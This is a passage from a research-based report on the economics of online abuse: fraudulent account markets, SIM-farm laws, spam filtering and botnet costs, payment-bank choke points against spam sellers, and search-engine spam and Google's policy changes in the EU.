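### What happened when platforms acted

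Two older studies followed prices while a platform was trying to disrupt the market. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. Twitter did not require a phone check at the time. The median price was 4 cents an account, and no merchant raised prices by more than 3 cents during the study. Some of the same merchants advertised Facebook accounts at 10 cents without a phone check and 45 cents to $1.50 with one, though the researchers could not test whether those offers were genuine.

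Even a check as mild as email confirmation raised the average price of Twitter accounts, from $30 per thousand to $47. The merchants earned an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 from Twitter accounts over a year, and in a typical active month they registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam.

The team then used patterns in how merchants named and registered accounts to identify several million more. Twitter suspended them, which removed an estimated 95% of the accounts these merchants had registered. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and 93% of those requests came from fraudulent accounts, so very few legitimate users seem to have been suspended.

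Immediately after the suspension, the team ordered 14,067 accounts from the ten merchants it believed had the largest stocks, and 90% were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later, 54% of a new batch were suspended on arrival. List prices hardly changed, but they no longer reflected the cost of a working account. At 4 cents per account with no refunds, that cost was 40 cents just after the suspension, ten times the list price, and about 9 cents two weeks later.

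The market recovered quickly because merchants still had the CAPTCHA solvers, email accounts and thousands of internet addresses they needed to replace the stock Twitter had destroyed. Thomas and colleagues concluded that to disrupt the market for long, Twitter would have to make registration more expensive and detect fraudulent accounts as merchants created them.

Google's intervention the following year targeted the supply of phone numbers. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), by many of the same researchers, describes a ten-month study in which they bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts. Slides on the work by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, give list prices of $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. SIM cards were selling for $140 to $420 per thousand, so the cheapest accounts cost less than a SIM card. Merchants could sell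 at that price because they verified several accounts with one number and got free numbers from internet calling services. As they exploited these free numbers, account prices fell by 30–40%.

In January, Google blocked some of the internet phone numbers and limited the others it knew about to one account each. It did the same for numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought accounts again in April, the internet carrier behind 80% of their first purchases accounted for only 12%. Some merchants had found internet calling services the researchers had not seen before, and merchants were registering as many accounts per number as Google allowed.

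The effect of Google's action seems to have lasted longer than that of Twitter's, at least for the three months or so until April. Google closed off a cheap source of phone numbers, which merchants could not replace as easily as a stock of accounts. But buyers could still get phone-verified accounts, and the price only returned to about what it had been before merchants discovered the free numbers.

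The researchers' figures also show why Google didn't block every carrier with an abuse problem. Legitimate users made up 41% of users at the internet carrier but 91–99% at the other most heavily abused carriers listed, so blocking those carriers completely would have affected far more honest people than merchants.

In December 2023, Microsoft obtained a court order in New York and seized websites run by a group it calls Storm-1152. Microsoft said the group had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars. The group also sold CAPTCHA solutions. Seizing a seller's website removes its customers' easiest way to buy, and the threat of legal action may discourage other sellers. But the 750 million figure measures how many accounts the group had created, so it gives little indication of how much harder accounts were to buy after the seizure. Other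 sellers can take over the group's customers if they have access to the same inputs.

### Laws against the suppliers

Russia has banned people from registering accounts for others. The University of Cambridge reports that as of September 2025, sellers had suspended codes for Russian numbers in response. Sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries. The ban quickly changed what sellers listed, but a buyer who wanted a Facebook account could choose another country for a few cents more. The ban would matter most to someone who needed a Russian number on Telegram or WhatsApp. Listings don't cover private sales, which may have continued.

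Britain has made it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason, punishable by an unlimited fine in England and Wales. The university dates the law to April 2025, but Comms Council UK's *UK bans the possession of Sim Farms* (2025) shows that the proposal was still before a parliamentary committee that May. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the ban took effect about six months later. Some businesses have legitimate reasons to use devices that hold several SIM cards, and the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives police and the public guidance on these uses.

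As the ban took effect, the mobile operator VodafoneThree announced that its cooperation with police had led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. Baldock also quotes a National Crime Agency official, who said SIM farms let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts". The arrests show that a carrier can spot farms on its own network, but they came from sharing intelligence and are not evidence that the new offence works.

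After about five weeks, it is too early to judge the ban by prices. The Cambridge index could provide a test, because it recorded an average price of 10 cents for British codes before the law. If the ban is working, that price should rise compared with codes for similar countries, or the stock of British codes should fall. But if sellers can keep British SIM cards abroad, the ban may change neither. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Crime and policing bill opinion* (2025) rated the government's plans for monitoring and evaluating the bill "very weak".

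### What stricter checks cost honest users

One code seller told The Jerusalem Post that its customers included "ordinary individuals concerned about protecting their personal data". The seller had an obvious interest in saying so, and *Your Code is 0000* suggests that evasion is the more common use of disposable numbers. The privacy concern is still real, because most people keep the same phone number for years and give it to many services, so anyone who combines those services' records can link the accounts. If the law also requires ID for every SIM card, the number is tied to a name. That could expose a whistleblower or someone hiding from a violent partner as easily as a fraudster.

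*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites, notes that privacy-conscious adults may choose text or email verification to avoid handing over more sensitive details. It adds that the same methods would appeal to people who sell verified accounts, because they are cheap and easy to repeat. Removing the text option to stop those sellers would also take it away from the adults who wanted privacy.

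Stricter checks also exclude people. Someone without accepted identity documents can't register a SIM card in their own name where the law requires ID, and platforms may refuse someone's number because their carrier has a bad reputation.

Changing how the check works can also cause problems. In February 2025 Google said it planned to replace texted codes, partly because of a fraud it calls traffic pumping. gHacks' *Gmail* (2025) explains that fraudsters get online services to text numbers the fraudsters control, and are paid for those texts. According to Android Authority's *Google shares details on its plan to ditch SMS codes* (2025), some users would instead send a text to Google, and in other cases Google would try to confirm the number with the carrier. In *Verification message is not getting sent*, a thread on a Google developer forum, a user reports that every attempt to send such a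 text failed. The reply suggested adding credit to the phone in case the carrier charged a premium rate.

Identity rules that burden honest users can also create new work for sellers. The middlemen who recruit migrant workers to pass Claude's identity check charge hundreds of times the average price of an SMS verification code in Russia.

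## Spam: filters, revenue and the banks behind the sales

A spammer who has bought working accounts still has to get messages past a filter and find people who will buy. Researchers have traced email spam from the computer that sends it to the bank that collects the customer's payment. Their work shows why spammers stayed in business despite excellent filters, and why a few banks mattered more than blocking millions of messages.

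### How a filter scores a message

A content filter usually turns each message into a score. One long-established method, naive Bayes, starts with the odds that any message is spam and adjusts them for each feature in the message, such as a word, a link or the sender's address. Suppose spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal numbers, so the odds start at 1 to 1. If the word "pharmacy" appears in 4% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, finding it multiplies the odds by 40. If the message also contains the name of the recipient's employer, which is 20 times as common in legitimate mail, the filter divides the odds by 20. The result is 2 to 1, a 67% probability of spam. The filter calculates these ratios from messages people have already sorted. The method is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent of one another.

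Newer filters use more elaborate models, but the operator still has to decide how high a score must be before the filter blocks a message. False positives limit how strict that threshold can be. Let P be the probability that a message is spam, and suppose that losing a legitimate message is λ times as bad as delivering a spam message. Blocking the message then has an expected cost of λ(1 − P), and delivering it has an expected cost of P. Blocking is the better choice only when

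P > λ/(1 + λ).

An operator who considers losing a legitimate message 99 times as bad as delivering a spam should block a message only if the probability that it is spam is above 99%. The pharmacy message, at 67%, gets through easily. The spammer only needs to create a little doubt. Operators can use a lower threshold if they move suspect mail to a junk folder instead of deleting it, since recipients can still retrieve legitimate messages.

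Spammers can also find out in advance how a filter will treat a message. Scientific American's *Spam*, an extract from a history of junk email, reports evidence that they used Hotmail and Yahoo accounts to fine-tune new campaigns until they got past the basic filters. A provider can't easily prevent this, because anyone can open an account and look at what arrives. But it can keep learning after the campaign starts, as thousands of recipients mark the message as junk.

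Spammers also hide behind things that legitimate users need. In *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of the whole spam business, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues found that 32% of the spam links they visited redirected to another address. About 40% of those apparently led through hacked websites, 9% through free hosting services and 6% through public link shorteners. A filter that blocked every shortened link would stop some of this spam, but it would also block a lot of ordinary mail. Webmail accounts appeal to spammers for the same reason, because no filter can block everything sent from Gmail.

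### From blocklists to rented botnets

Mail servers can also reject a message without examining its content if the sender's internet address is on a blocklist of known spam sources. Spammers used to relay their mail through badly configured servers that passed on messages from anyone. According to Levchenko and colleagues, the spread of blocklists and large-scale efforts to shut these relays pushed spammers towards botnets, networks of infected computers controlled by a remote operator. Some botnet operators then began renting out their networks to other spammers.

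A botnet supplies thousands of sending addresses, most of them belonging to people who don't know their computers are infected. Blocklists still identify these addresses quickly. In 2008, researchers checked 40,864 computers in the Storm botnet against one widely used blocklist, and 81% appeared on it at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half.

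But an hour and a half can be long enough if a replacement is cheap. Levchenko and colleagues cite prices of about $200 per thousand infected computers in Western countries and $5–10 per thousand in Asia. The computers in the botnet that Scientific American describes sent an average of 152 messages a minute. A spammer who pays one cent for a computer and uses it at that rate for 90 minutes pays

$0.01 ÷ (152 × 90) = $0.00000073 per message,

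or 73 cents per million. With a Western computer at 20 cents, the cost is about $15 per million. These are rough figures. They leave out the programmers who write and run the botnet's software, but they also ignore the mail a computer can go on sending to servers that don't use the blocklist.

Address blocking produces false positives too. In Storm, the researchers saw 19 infected computers sharing one address at an academic network in North Carolina, probably with many healthy ones. Spammers can also attack the blocklists. In three months of 2010, the Rustock botnet sent links to more than 13 million different web domains, nearly all of them garbage, which Levchenko and colleagues describe as an attempt to poison the lists.

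### What 350 million messages earned

Stefan Savage, who defended CAPTCHAs as a way of driving out the least profitable schemes, was also on the team that infiltrated Storm. He describes the method in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011). Storm's operators sent instructions from a few central servers, through a layer of infected computers, to the computers that sent the spam. The team let some of its own machines become part of that layer. As instructions passed through them, the team's software replaced links to an online pharmacy with links to a copy it had built. The copy showed an error message when a visitor tried to check out, so nobody paid.

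The team watched the pharmacy campaign for 26 days in March and April 2008, and Storm was sending its messages on 19 of them.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned for sending | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or a little over $100 a day. The team estimated that it had seen about 1.5% of the botnet's activity, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign at around $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500 on the days when it was active. At the higher rate, a year of continuous sending would bring in about $3.5 million. That estimate could be far off because it is based on only 28 orders. Savage told ;login: that the study had probably understated sales, because the team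 replaced its web domains less often than real spammers did, which gave blocklists more time to catch its links.

The filters at large providers stopped nearly all of the spam. In the team's test accounts, Gmail let fewer than 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, and Hotmail let through none. If every provider had matched Gmail, only about 24,000 of the 348 million messages would have reached an inbox, and 44% of the people who received one would have had to click on it to produce 10,522 visits. Hardly any advertisement gets such a high response, so most of the visitors must have had weaker filters. The team did find many small mail domains that appeared to have no effective protection. Further improvements at Gmail would therefore have done little to reduce the spammers' income, most of which came from people whose mail was poorly filtered.

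The campaign would have earned $7.86 per million messages. Spammers who advertise for someone else's shop receive only a commission, which the team assumed was half, or $3.93 per million. Hiring someone to send the messages cost a bit under $80 per million at the time, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost about 95 cents of every dollar spent on delivery.

Storm's operators nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. The team suggested this was because they were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves instead of renting the botnet to another spammer, since the pharmacy campaign and the campaigns that spread Storm's own malware had almost identical mixes of recipients. If the operators could add infected computers at the cheaper Asian price, sending would have cost them about 73 cents per million messages, well below the $3.93 they earned. Filters would have had to eliminate four-fifths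 of the remaining sales to wipe out that margin. At the Western price, sending would have cost about $15 per million, more than the operators earned.

A spam business can survive a filter that stops nearly all its mail. Each improvement to the filter reduces the revenue per message, but it ends the business only when that revenue drops below the cost of sending another message. Until then, a spammer can make up for lost sales by sending more mail, which raises everyone else's handling costs.

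Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. So each dollar of revenue came with roughly $100 of costs to other people. This ratio understates the problem because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. Their cost figure is also well below the $50 billion that other writers often cite, and they note that it would be much higher without firms' existing investment in filtering.

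The same arithmetic helps show where AI-written spam would pay. Storm's software already varied its messages by filling in templates, so spammers didn't need a language model to avoid sending identical text. If having a model write each message separately cost a hundredth of a cent, a million messages would cost $100, more than twelve times what Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per million. A bulk spammer would do better to have the model write a few thousand templates and reuse them. But a fraudster who hopes to take $1,000 from each victim would cover the cost with one victim per ten million messages, so individually written text makes sense for fraud at a much higher cost per message than it does for selling pills.

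An email provider has to examine legitimate mail as well as spam, so running a large model on every message would be expensive. It could run cheaper checks first and use the model only for doubtful cases. But well-written fraudulent messages resemble ordinary correspondence, and a filter that is stricter about them will also block more legitimate mail.

### From the click to the bank

If filtering could not make spam unprofitable, defenders needed to find something else that spammers depended on. Levchenko and colleagues looked for it by tracing everything that happens after the message arrives. They divide the spam value chain into three stages. Advertising covers sending the message and getting someone to click. Click support covers the web domain, the servers that translate its name into an internet address, and the hosting of the site. Realization covers taking payment and delivering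 the goods.

One of their orders shows how many parties a single sale involved. On 27 October 2010, a botnet called Grum sent an advertisement for Viagra that linked to a domain registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A machine in China translated the domain name into an address, and a machine in Brazil supplied the shop's pages. The checkout page came from Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. Ten days later a package arrived from Chennai, India.

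To see how typical this was, the team collected 969 million spam links between August and October 2010, from anti-spam companies and from infected machines kept under its control. Because many were duplicates, its software could cover the domains in 98% of the links by visiting nearly 15 million of them. It then grouped similar pages and matched them to the affiliate programmes behind the shops, which typically paid spammers a commission of 30–50%. The team concentrated on drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and found 45 programmes and shop brands selling them through 69,002 domains.

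Finally, the team attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, using a new card each time, and worked with the card issuer to identify the bank that received each payment. Seventy-six purchases were authorised and 56 went through completely. All but seven of those 56 orders arrived, so the sellers were mostly real businesses with goods to ship. They had good reason to deliver, because a customer who receives nothing can ask the card company for a refund, and a shop with too many refunds can lose its bank account.

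Payments were far more concentrated than any other part of the chain. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the spam advertising these goods. The team found no similar bottleneck among the suppliers who shipped the products.

The 95% figure assumes that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, because the team could not buy from every domain. Its test purchases contradicted this assumption only twice. The figure also leaves out pornography and gambling, two popular kinds of spam that the team did not study, as well as fraud that never involves a card payment.

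### Why a bank is harder to replace than a domain

Concentration alone doesn't create a choke point. One Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names) registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but spammers could easily have switched to another.

| Resource | Largest providers' share in 2010 | Alternatives | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% at one registrar | About 900 accredited registrars | Minutes, often for under $1 in bulk |
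| Web hosting | Just over 10% at one company | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | On demand, from about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Over 95% at three banks | Few banks that knowingly accept such sellers | Five days to several weeks, plus fees and the money the old bank keeps |

For years, defenders had tried to cut off spammers' cheaper resources, such as domains and hosting. Spammers responded to domain closures by buying throwaway domains in bulk and redirecting visitors from them to a more permanent shop. Some paid hosting companies extra to ignore complaints. Others spread a site over thousands of infected computers and kept changing which ones visitors reached, so shutting down any one computer made little difference.

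Botnets were similarly resilient. When one of Storm's go-betweens failed, the computers that relied on it automatically switched to another. A defender would have had to take over the central instructions. Savage told ;login: that his team had broken one of the cryptographic keys protecting them and could, in principle, have seized the whole network, but decided against it on ethical grounds. Even a complete takeover would have removed only one sender. The affiliate programmes hired spammers on commission, and Levchenko and colleagues collected spam from at least four other large botnets in 2010, so a programme that lost one botnet could still get customers through the others.

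Banks are harder to replace because of how card payments work, which McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*. The bank that issued the customer's card sends the money through a network such as Visa to the shop's bank, known as the acquiring bank. If the customer disputes the payment and the shop has vanished, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund. It therefore checks new shops before accepting them and charges risky ones more. A low-risk shop might pay under 2% of its sales in processing fees, while a high-risk one might pay 10% or more.

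Acquiring banks also commonly hold back 10% of a risky shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days. If a shop sells $500,000 a month and its bank keeps a tenth for six months, the bank will be holding about $300,000 at any time. The shop can lose all of it if the bank closes the account over a complaint of criminal activity. This risk adds to L, the expected loss from being caught in the break-even condition, even if nobody finds or arrests the owner.

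Levchenko and colleagues checked the banks again over the four months after their study. Many programmes still used the same bank. Others had moved, nearly always to a bank already on the team's list, and only one new bank appeared. We would expect this pattern if very few banks were willing to take this business.

The team suggested that American card-issuing banks could refuse certain online payments to the banks on such a list. A few test purchases would keep the list current, and the issuing banks could update it faster than a shop could open a new account. Refusing payments this way would also avoid having to persuade a bank in a country where selling the goods might be legal. American banks had already begun refusing some payments to gambling sites. But refusing every pharmacy payment to a particular foreign bank would also block payments to honest pharmacies that used it, and the team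 expected serious political obstacles.

### What happened when card networks acted

Card networks and brand owners adopted a different version of the idea. In June 2011, Visa classified online pharmacies as high risk, increased its fines and required any bank that took on new high-risk online shops to have $100 million in equity capital. Brand owners had already agreed a complaints procedure with the payment companies. Under this procedure, a brand owner buys a counterfeit product and reports the purchase to the card network, which identifies the acquiring bank and tells it to deal with the shop or face a fine.

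McCoy and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Click Trajectories*, watched the results. Over two years they attempted 676 purchases from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 counterfeit-software programmes. The 429 that succeeded went through 30 banks. The team also obtained details of about 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programmes, and followed what the programmes told their affiliates.

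Software sellers suffered most. In November 2011 a large software manufacturer began a sustained series of complaints against accounts that took payments for counterfeit copies. Until then, four banks had handled all the team's software purchases. Three of the four soon disappeared from the data, and the sellers tried eleven others. McCoy and colleagues call the result the "decimation" of counterfeit software sales paid for by credit card. Part of the disruption was coincidental, because a Baltic banking crisis hit one of the four banks at the same time, but that doesn't explain why two other banks stopped appearing or why the new ones didn't restore normal business.

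The effect on pharmacies was weaker, which the team attributes to less careful targeting. Some programmes closed, some turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and some completed fewer of the orders customers tried to place. Many others found new banks. A Latvian bank closed nearly all its accounts of this kind in February 2011, and the most heavily used bank, in Azerbaijan, lost much of the trade after *Click Trajectories* named it. By 2012 pharmacies were using banks in Mauritius, Georgia and China, and other banks in Azerbaijan.

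A comparison of the two trades suggests that persistence matters more than how much a seller loses at any one time. A seller can survive losing one account if the next one lasts a year. If a brand owner keeps making test purchases and complaining about every new account, the seller repeatedly loses weeks of sales and whatever money the bank is holding. Each complaint takes the brand owner the price of a test purchase and some staff time. The software manufacturer was protecting its own products, so it had a reason to keep going. Drug sales affected many companies, each of which could leave the work to the others.

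One pharmacy programme adapted by keeping accounts at several banks at once, so that a single closure wouldn't stop its sales. Others relied on payment processors, which arrange bank accounts on behalf of many shops. Six pharmacy programmes, including most of the largest, moved from one Azerbaijani bank to another at about the same time in early 2011, which suggests that they shared a processor. Sharing a processor saves each programme the trouble of finding banks, but one closure can then affect all of them.

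Some sellers became much better at recognising and refusing test purchases. This helps hide their banks from investigators, but they lose a sale whenever their staff or software wrongly flag a real customer as suspicious. The refusals also make the study's results harder to interpret, because the team could not always tell whether a seller had spotted the researchers or had no working bank account. Sellers refused 45% of the team's attempts to buy software and 32% of its attempts to buy drugs.

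*Priceless* measures what happened to sellers' payments, and a fall in counterfeit software sales doesn't necessarily mean a fall in spam. Spammers work on commission and can switch to advertising something else. An intervention that hurts one product will reduce total spam only if spammers can't earn as much from advertising another.

### Sellers who don't need a card network

Card networks have this power because the customers are ordinary shoppers. McCoy and colleagues cite records from one large online pharmacy that took more than 95% of its revenue through cards. Alternatives such as money transfers brought in very little.

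Cryptocurrency removes the acquiring bank from the transaction, along with its checks, its refunds and the money it holds back. A seller whose customers will pay this way has no account for a brand owner to complain about. A pharmacy that advertises by spam would struggle to get customers to do so. Someone who clicks on an advertisement for pills may not own any cryptocurrency, and many would give up rather than buy some. They would also be sending money to an unknown shop with no way to get it back. If 95% of a shop's revenue comes from cards and one in five of those customers will switch, the shop still loses about three-quarters of its sales when it loses its bank.

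The choke point is probably weaker, though perhaps not absent, for businesses that sell to other offenders, since their customers are fewer, more technically skilled and used to unusual ways of paying. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that knock websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. Undermining the payment system these services used limited what they could do and made accepting payments riskier, even though their customers knew they were paying for an attack. Such sellers have since had ten more years to get used to cryptocurrency, though a seller who accepts it may still need an exchange to turn it into ordinary money.

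Account merchants and CAPTCHA solvers can therefore avoid the card networks more easily than a counterfeit pharmacy can. But if their customers are spammers advertising a shop that sells handbags or pills, a bank that closes the shop's account also reduces the merchants' and solvers' income, even if they accept only cryptocurrency. A bank cannot reduce a merchant's income this way if the merchant's customers are running a political campaign.

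## Search ranking and AI-text detection: evasion sold in the open

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the work of getting a web page to appear higher in search results. Some of what SEO companies sell breaks the search engines' rules, but they seldom need to hide it. They advertise, sign contracts and take card payments, whereas a counterfeit pharmacy has to hide its business from its bank.

### A rule with no pass mark

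Manipulating a search ranking can partly succeed, whereas a CAPTCHA solution either works or fails. A page that moves from twelfth place to eighth benefits even if it never reaches the top. Good positions are also scarce, so a page that climbs into the top ten pushes another out, whereas a CAPTCHA farm's customers lose nothing when it solves a puzzle for someone else. When a search engine demotes a page for cheating, the next page therefore moves up, and it may have cheated too.

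Search engines publish general advice but keep the exact ranking formula secret, because sellers would otherwise build pages to fit it. The secrecy also makes it hard for customers to know what they are buying. Someone who pays for a CAPTCHA answer learns within seconds whether it worked, while an SEO customer may wait months. Rankings also change for so many reasons that an agency can take credit for a rise and blame the search engine for a fall.

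*“Black Hat” Search Engine Optimization* (2014), a law review article, uses the trade's division between white-hat techniques, which search engines accept, and black-hat techniques, which they forbid. White-hat techniques include writing accurate page titles and descriptions, which Google encourages. But according to Wang, Der and colleagues in *Search + Seizure* (2014), such changes are too weak to win much traffic from popular searches, so agencies have a reason to offer stronger techniques.

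Permitted and forbidden links can be almost identical. Google's current spam rules let a company pay for a link as advertising if a tag marks the link as ineligible for ranking credit. Without the tag, the same link is spam. Readers see no difference, and one agency can sell both kinds. In the 2010s the SEO software company Ahrefs asked website owners what they would charge for a link. The average was roughly $350, enough to buy 350,000 solved CAPTCHAs at $1 per thousand. Links cost this much because few websites have a reputation that Google trusts.

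Selling an untagged link is not in itself a crime, though an undisclosed advertisement may break consumer law. The search engine's main penalty is to demote the buyer's site, and the agency keeps its fee. The expected loss L in the break-even condition therefore falls mostly on the buyer, who may not know which techniques the agency used.

### What the forbidden products exploit

Google's early advantage over other search engines came from counting links as recommendations and giving more weight to links from pages that many others linked to, so a paid link is a purchased recommendation. In February 2011, the New York Times reported that thousands of links on mostly unrelated websites had helped the department store J. C. Penney rank first for searches such as "dresses". Penney denied arranging the links and dismissed its SEO firm. After the newspaper alerted Google, the store's rank for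 one luggage search fell from first to 71st within two hours.

Mass-produced pages exploit the way search engines match a page's words to the user's query. Few websites compete for an unusual query, so someone who publishes pages for 100,000 of them can draw a few visitors from each. Copying text was once the cheapest way to fill these pages. AI made original text nearly as cheap, and Hughes and colleagues list SEO fraud among the already automated trades that AI has affected most. The Decoder describes a Polish satellite internet provider that had published more than 300,000 AI-written blog posts since February 2023 and drew millions of hits within months. At illustrative prices of $10 per post for human writers and one cent for a model, 300,000 posts would cost $3 million or $3,000, and each AI-written post would need to earn only a cent to cover its cost.

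Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on its domain. A payday lender can therefore rent space on a respected site for a page, which then ranks higher than it would on the lender's own site. The trade calls this "parasite SEO". Buying an abandoned domain works similarly, and Google's rules give the example of casino pages on a domain that once belonged to a primary school.

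Criminals who hack a website get its reputation without paying for it. For *Juice* (2013), Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network of hacked sites that steered searchers to scams. Unlike the botnets that send email spam, the network was modest in size and its membership changed slowly. The researchers took this as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it, since an operator who keeps losing sites has to keep hacking new ones.

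### What demotion, warnings and seizures did to counterfeit sellers

*Search + Seizure* traced the trade in counterfeit luxury goods from search results to orders. Every day from November 2013 to July 2014, the team checked Google's top 100 results for 1,600 search terms covering 16 brands and product types. They found 2.7 million results that led to counterfeit shops. Most went through hacked sites that showed Google one page and sent human visitors to another. For the five worst-affected brands, these results at times made up 31–42% of the top 100.

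To estimate sales, the team created 1,408 test orders at 290 shops without paying for them. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the difference between two test order numbers showed how many other orders had been placed in between. This method overstates sales because shops issued the number before the customer paid, but it shows when business rose or fell.

Orders tended to follow a campaign's visibility in the search results. One large campaign lost most of its top-100 results in December 2013. Its orders soon fell, and its shops then stopped processing payments. The team could not separate the possible causes. Google may have demoted the pages, or the campaign may have stopped promoting them, and Google had also put warnings on half of those that remained. Another campaign had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014, yet its orders stayed high while it still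 had hundreds in the top 100. In this case at least, pushing results off the first page was not enough to bring orders down.

Google's warnings that a site might be hacked appeared on only 2.5% of the counterfeiters' results. Google usually labelled only a site's home page, although the inner pages were often the ones that redirected visitors. Extending each label to the whole site would have increased the number of labelled results by half. Labels also took an average of 13–32 days to appear after the team first saw a site, and users could still click through.

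Brand owners went to court to seize the shops' domains. Two companies acting for them seized almost 40,000 domains over about two years, but only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the study (3.9%) lost theirs while it ran. The average seized shop had already been visible for seven to ten weeks. After 187 of the 290 seizures, the campaign behind the shop redirected its traffic to another shop, typically within one or two weeks. Orders at one British shop fell immediately after a seizure, but the campaign had a replacement running within 24 hours.

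Seizures achieved little because a new domain cost a few dollars, while seizing one cost 50 to 100 times as much. One counterfeit Chanel shop received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014 and took about one order per 151 visits. Wang and colleagues mention a typical counterfeit handbag that costs $20 to make and sells for $250. At that margin, a visit would be worth about $1.50 before shipping and promotion, so a $10 domain would pay for itself after seven visits. The Chanel campaign had also moved its visitors to a second domain before the first was seized.

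The researchers recommended acting against whole campaigns instead of individual pages and shops. They traced 58% of the counterfeiters' search results to 52 campaigns, and the purchases they completed went through only three banks, which suggests that payments were a choke point here, as they were for spam. But dozens of campaigns competed for the same searches, and when one disappeared, others took its place.

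### Google's broader changes to its rules

Google has also changed its ranking formula to make whole classes of forbidden products less valuable. Two of the best-known changes are Panda (2011) and Penguin (2012). The figures in the table come from Google.

| Change | Main targets | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, February 2011 | Copied and low-quality pages | Noticeably changed 11.8% of US searches |
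| Penguin, April 2012 | Link schemes and pages stuffed with keywords | Noticeably changed about 3.1% of searches in English |
| March 2024 update | Mass-produced pages, abandoned domains and rented space | Cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 45% |

The first two figures measure how much the search results changed, not how much cheating stopped. The third figure, 45%, is closer to a measure of success and exceeded Google's forecast of 40%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google March 2024 Core Update*. But Google decided which content counted as low-quality, so the 45% would include any pages it wrongly demoted.

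Penguin unintentionally gave companies a way to harm competitors, by buying links that could get the competitor's site demoted. Google responded in October 2012 with a tool that let site owners disown links they hadn't asked for. In 2016 it changed Penguin to ignore bad links instead of demoting the site they pointed to. An ignored link doesn't help its buyer or harm an innocent site, but it also means a buyer who gets caught loses only the price of the link.

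The 2024 changes hurt some sites that may have done nothing wrong. Swipe Insight's *Four Major Trends from Google's March Core & Spam Updates* (2024) reports that many ad-funded information sites lost visibility. Sites that had lost traffic in the September 2023 update did not get it back. Reddit gained over the same period, partly because of a separate Google change that favoured forums. A wrongly demoted site has a harder time proving the mistake than someone whose email bounces, because Google never promised the site a position.

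### The rule on rented space and the EU's inquiry

Google introduced its site reputation abuse policy in March 2024 and widened it that November. The revision made it hard to escape a penalty by moving the offending pages elsewhere on the same domain. Google warned in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that such a move could look like evasion and lead to broader action.

Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews with paid links were ordinary sources of income. Search Engine Roundtable reported in a December 2024 headline that Forbes had dismissed freelancers over Google's anti-spam policy. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to treat business users fairly. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money,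 according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google replied in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* that the inquiry risked rewarding bad actors and that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

Google risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. On 30 August 2026 it stopped applying its site reputation penalties to searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) calls this an adjustment to enforcement. The Commission's spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy", according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026).

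In Europe, Google may now treat the section as separate from the rest of the site. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that demotion pushes a page below where it would otherwise rank, while separation only removes the advantage it got from its host. A casino page on a newspaper's site would then compete with other casino pages on its own merits. Google took a similar approach to bad links in 2016, and it harms publishers whom a reviewer misjudges less than demotion would.

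Separation is also more lenient toward publishers that really are renting out their reputation. Under the old policy, a publisher that sold space risked losing traffic the section could have earned by itself. Under separation, it risks only the extra traffic, so L is close to zero and the publisher loses little by trying again. Google says separation happens "over time", and the page may keep earning until then. How much this matters depends on how quickly Google acts, and Google gives no figure for that.

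Google also published clearer criteria, which it applies worldwide. Its reviewers consider whether the host site controls the content, who takes responsibility for it and whether it appears elsewhere, but no single factor is decisive. A coupon section that the publisher helps to edit is probably acceptable, as is a cooking section by a named freelancer, even if the section has paid links to shops. An unsigned article about cannabis oil that was copied from a marketplace and can't be reached from the publication's menus probably isn't acceptable.

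The publishers had power that CAPTCHA farms and account merchants lack because their business was legal. A business that operates openly can complain to a regulator that a safeguard costs it money, and the regulator may agree. The legal market also contains many honest firms whose products resemble the forbidden ones, so a defender can't act against the whole market.

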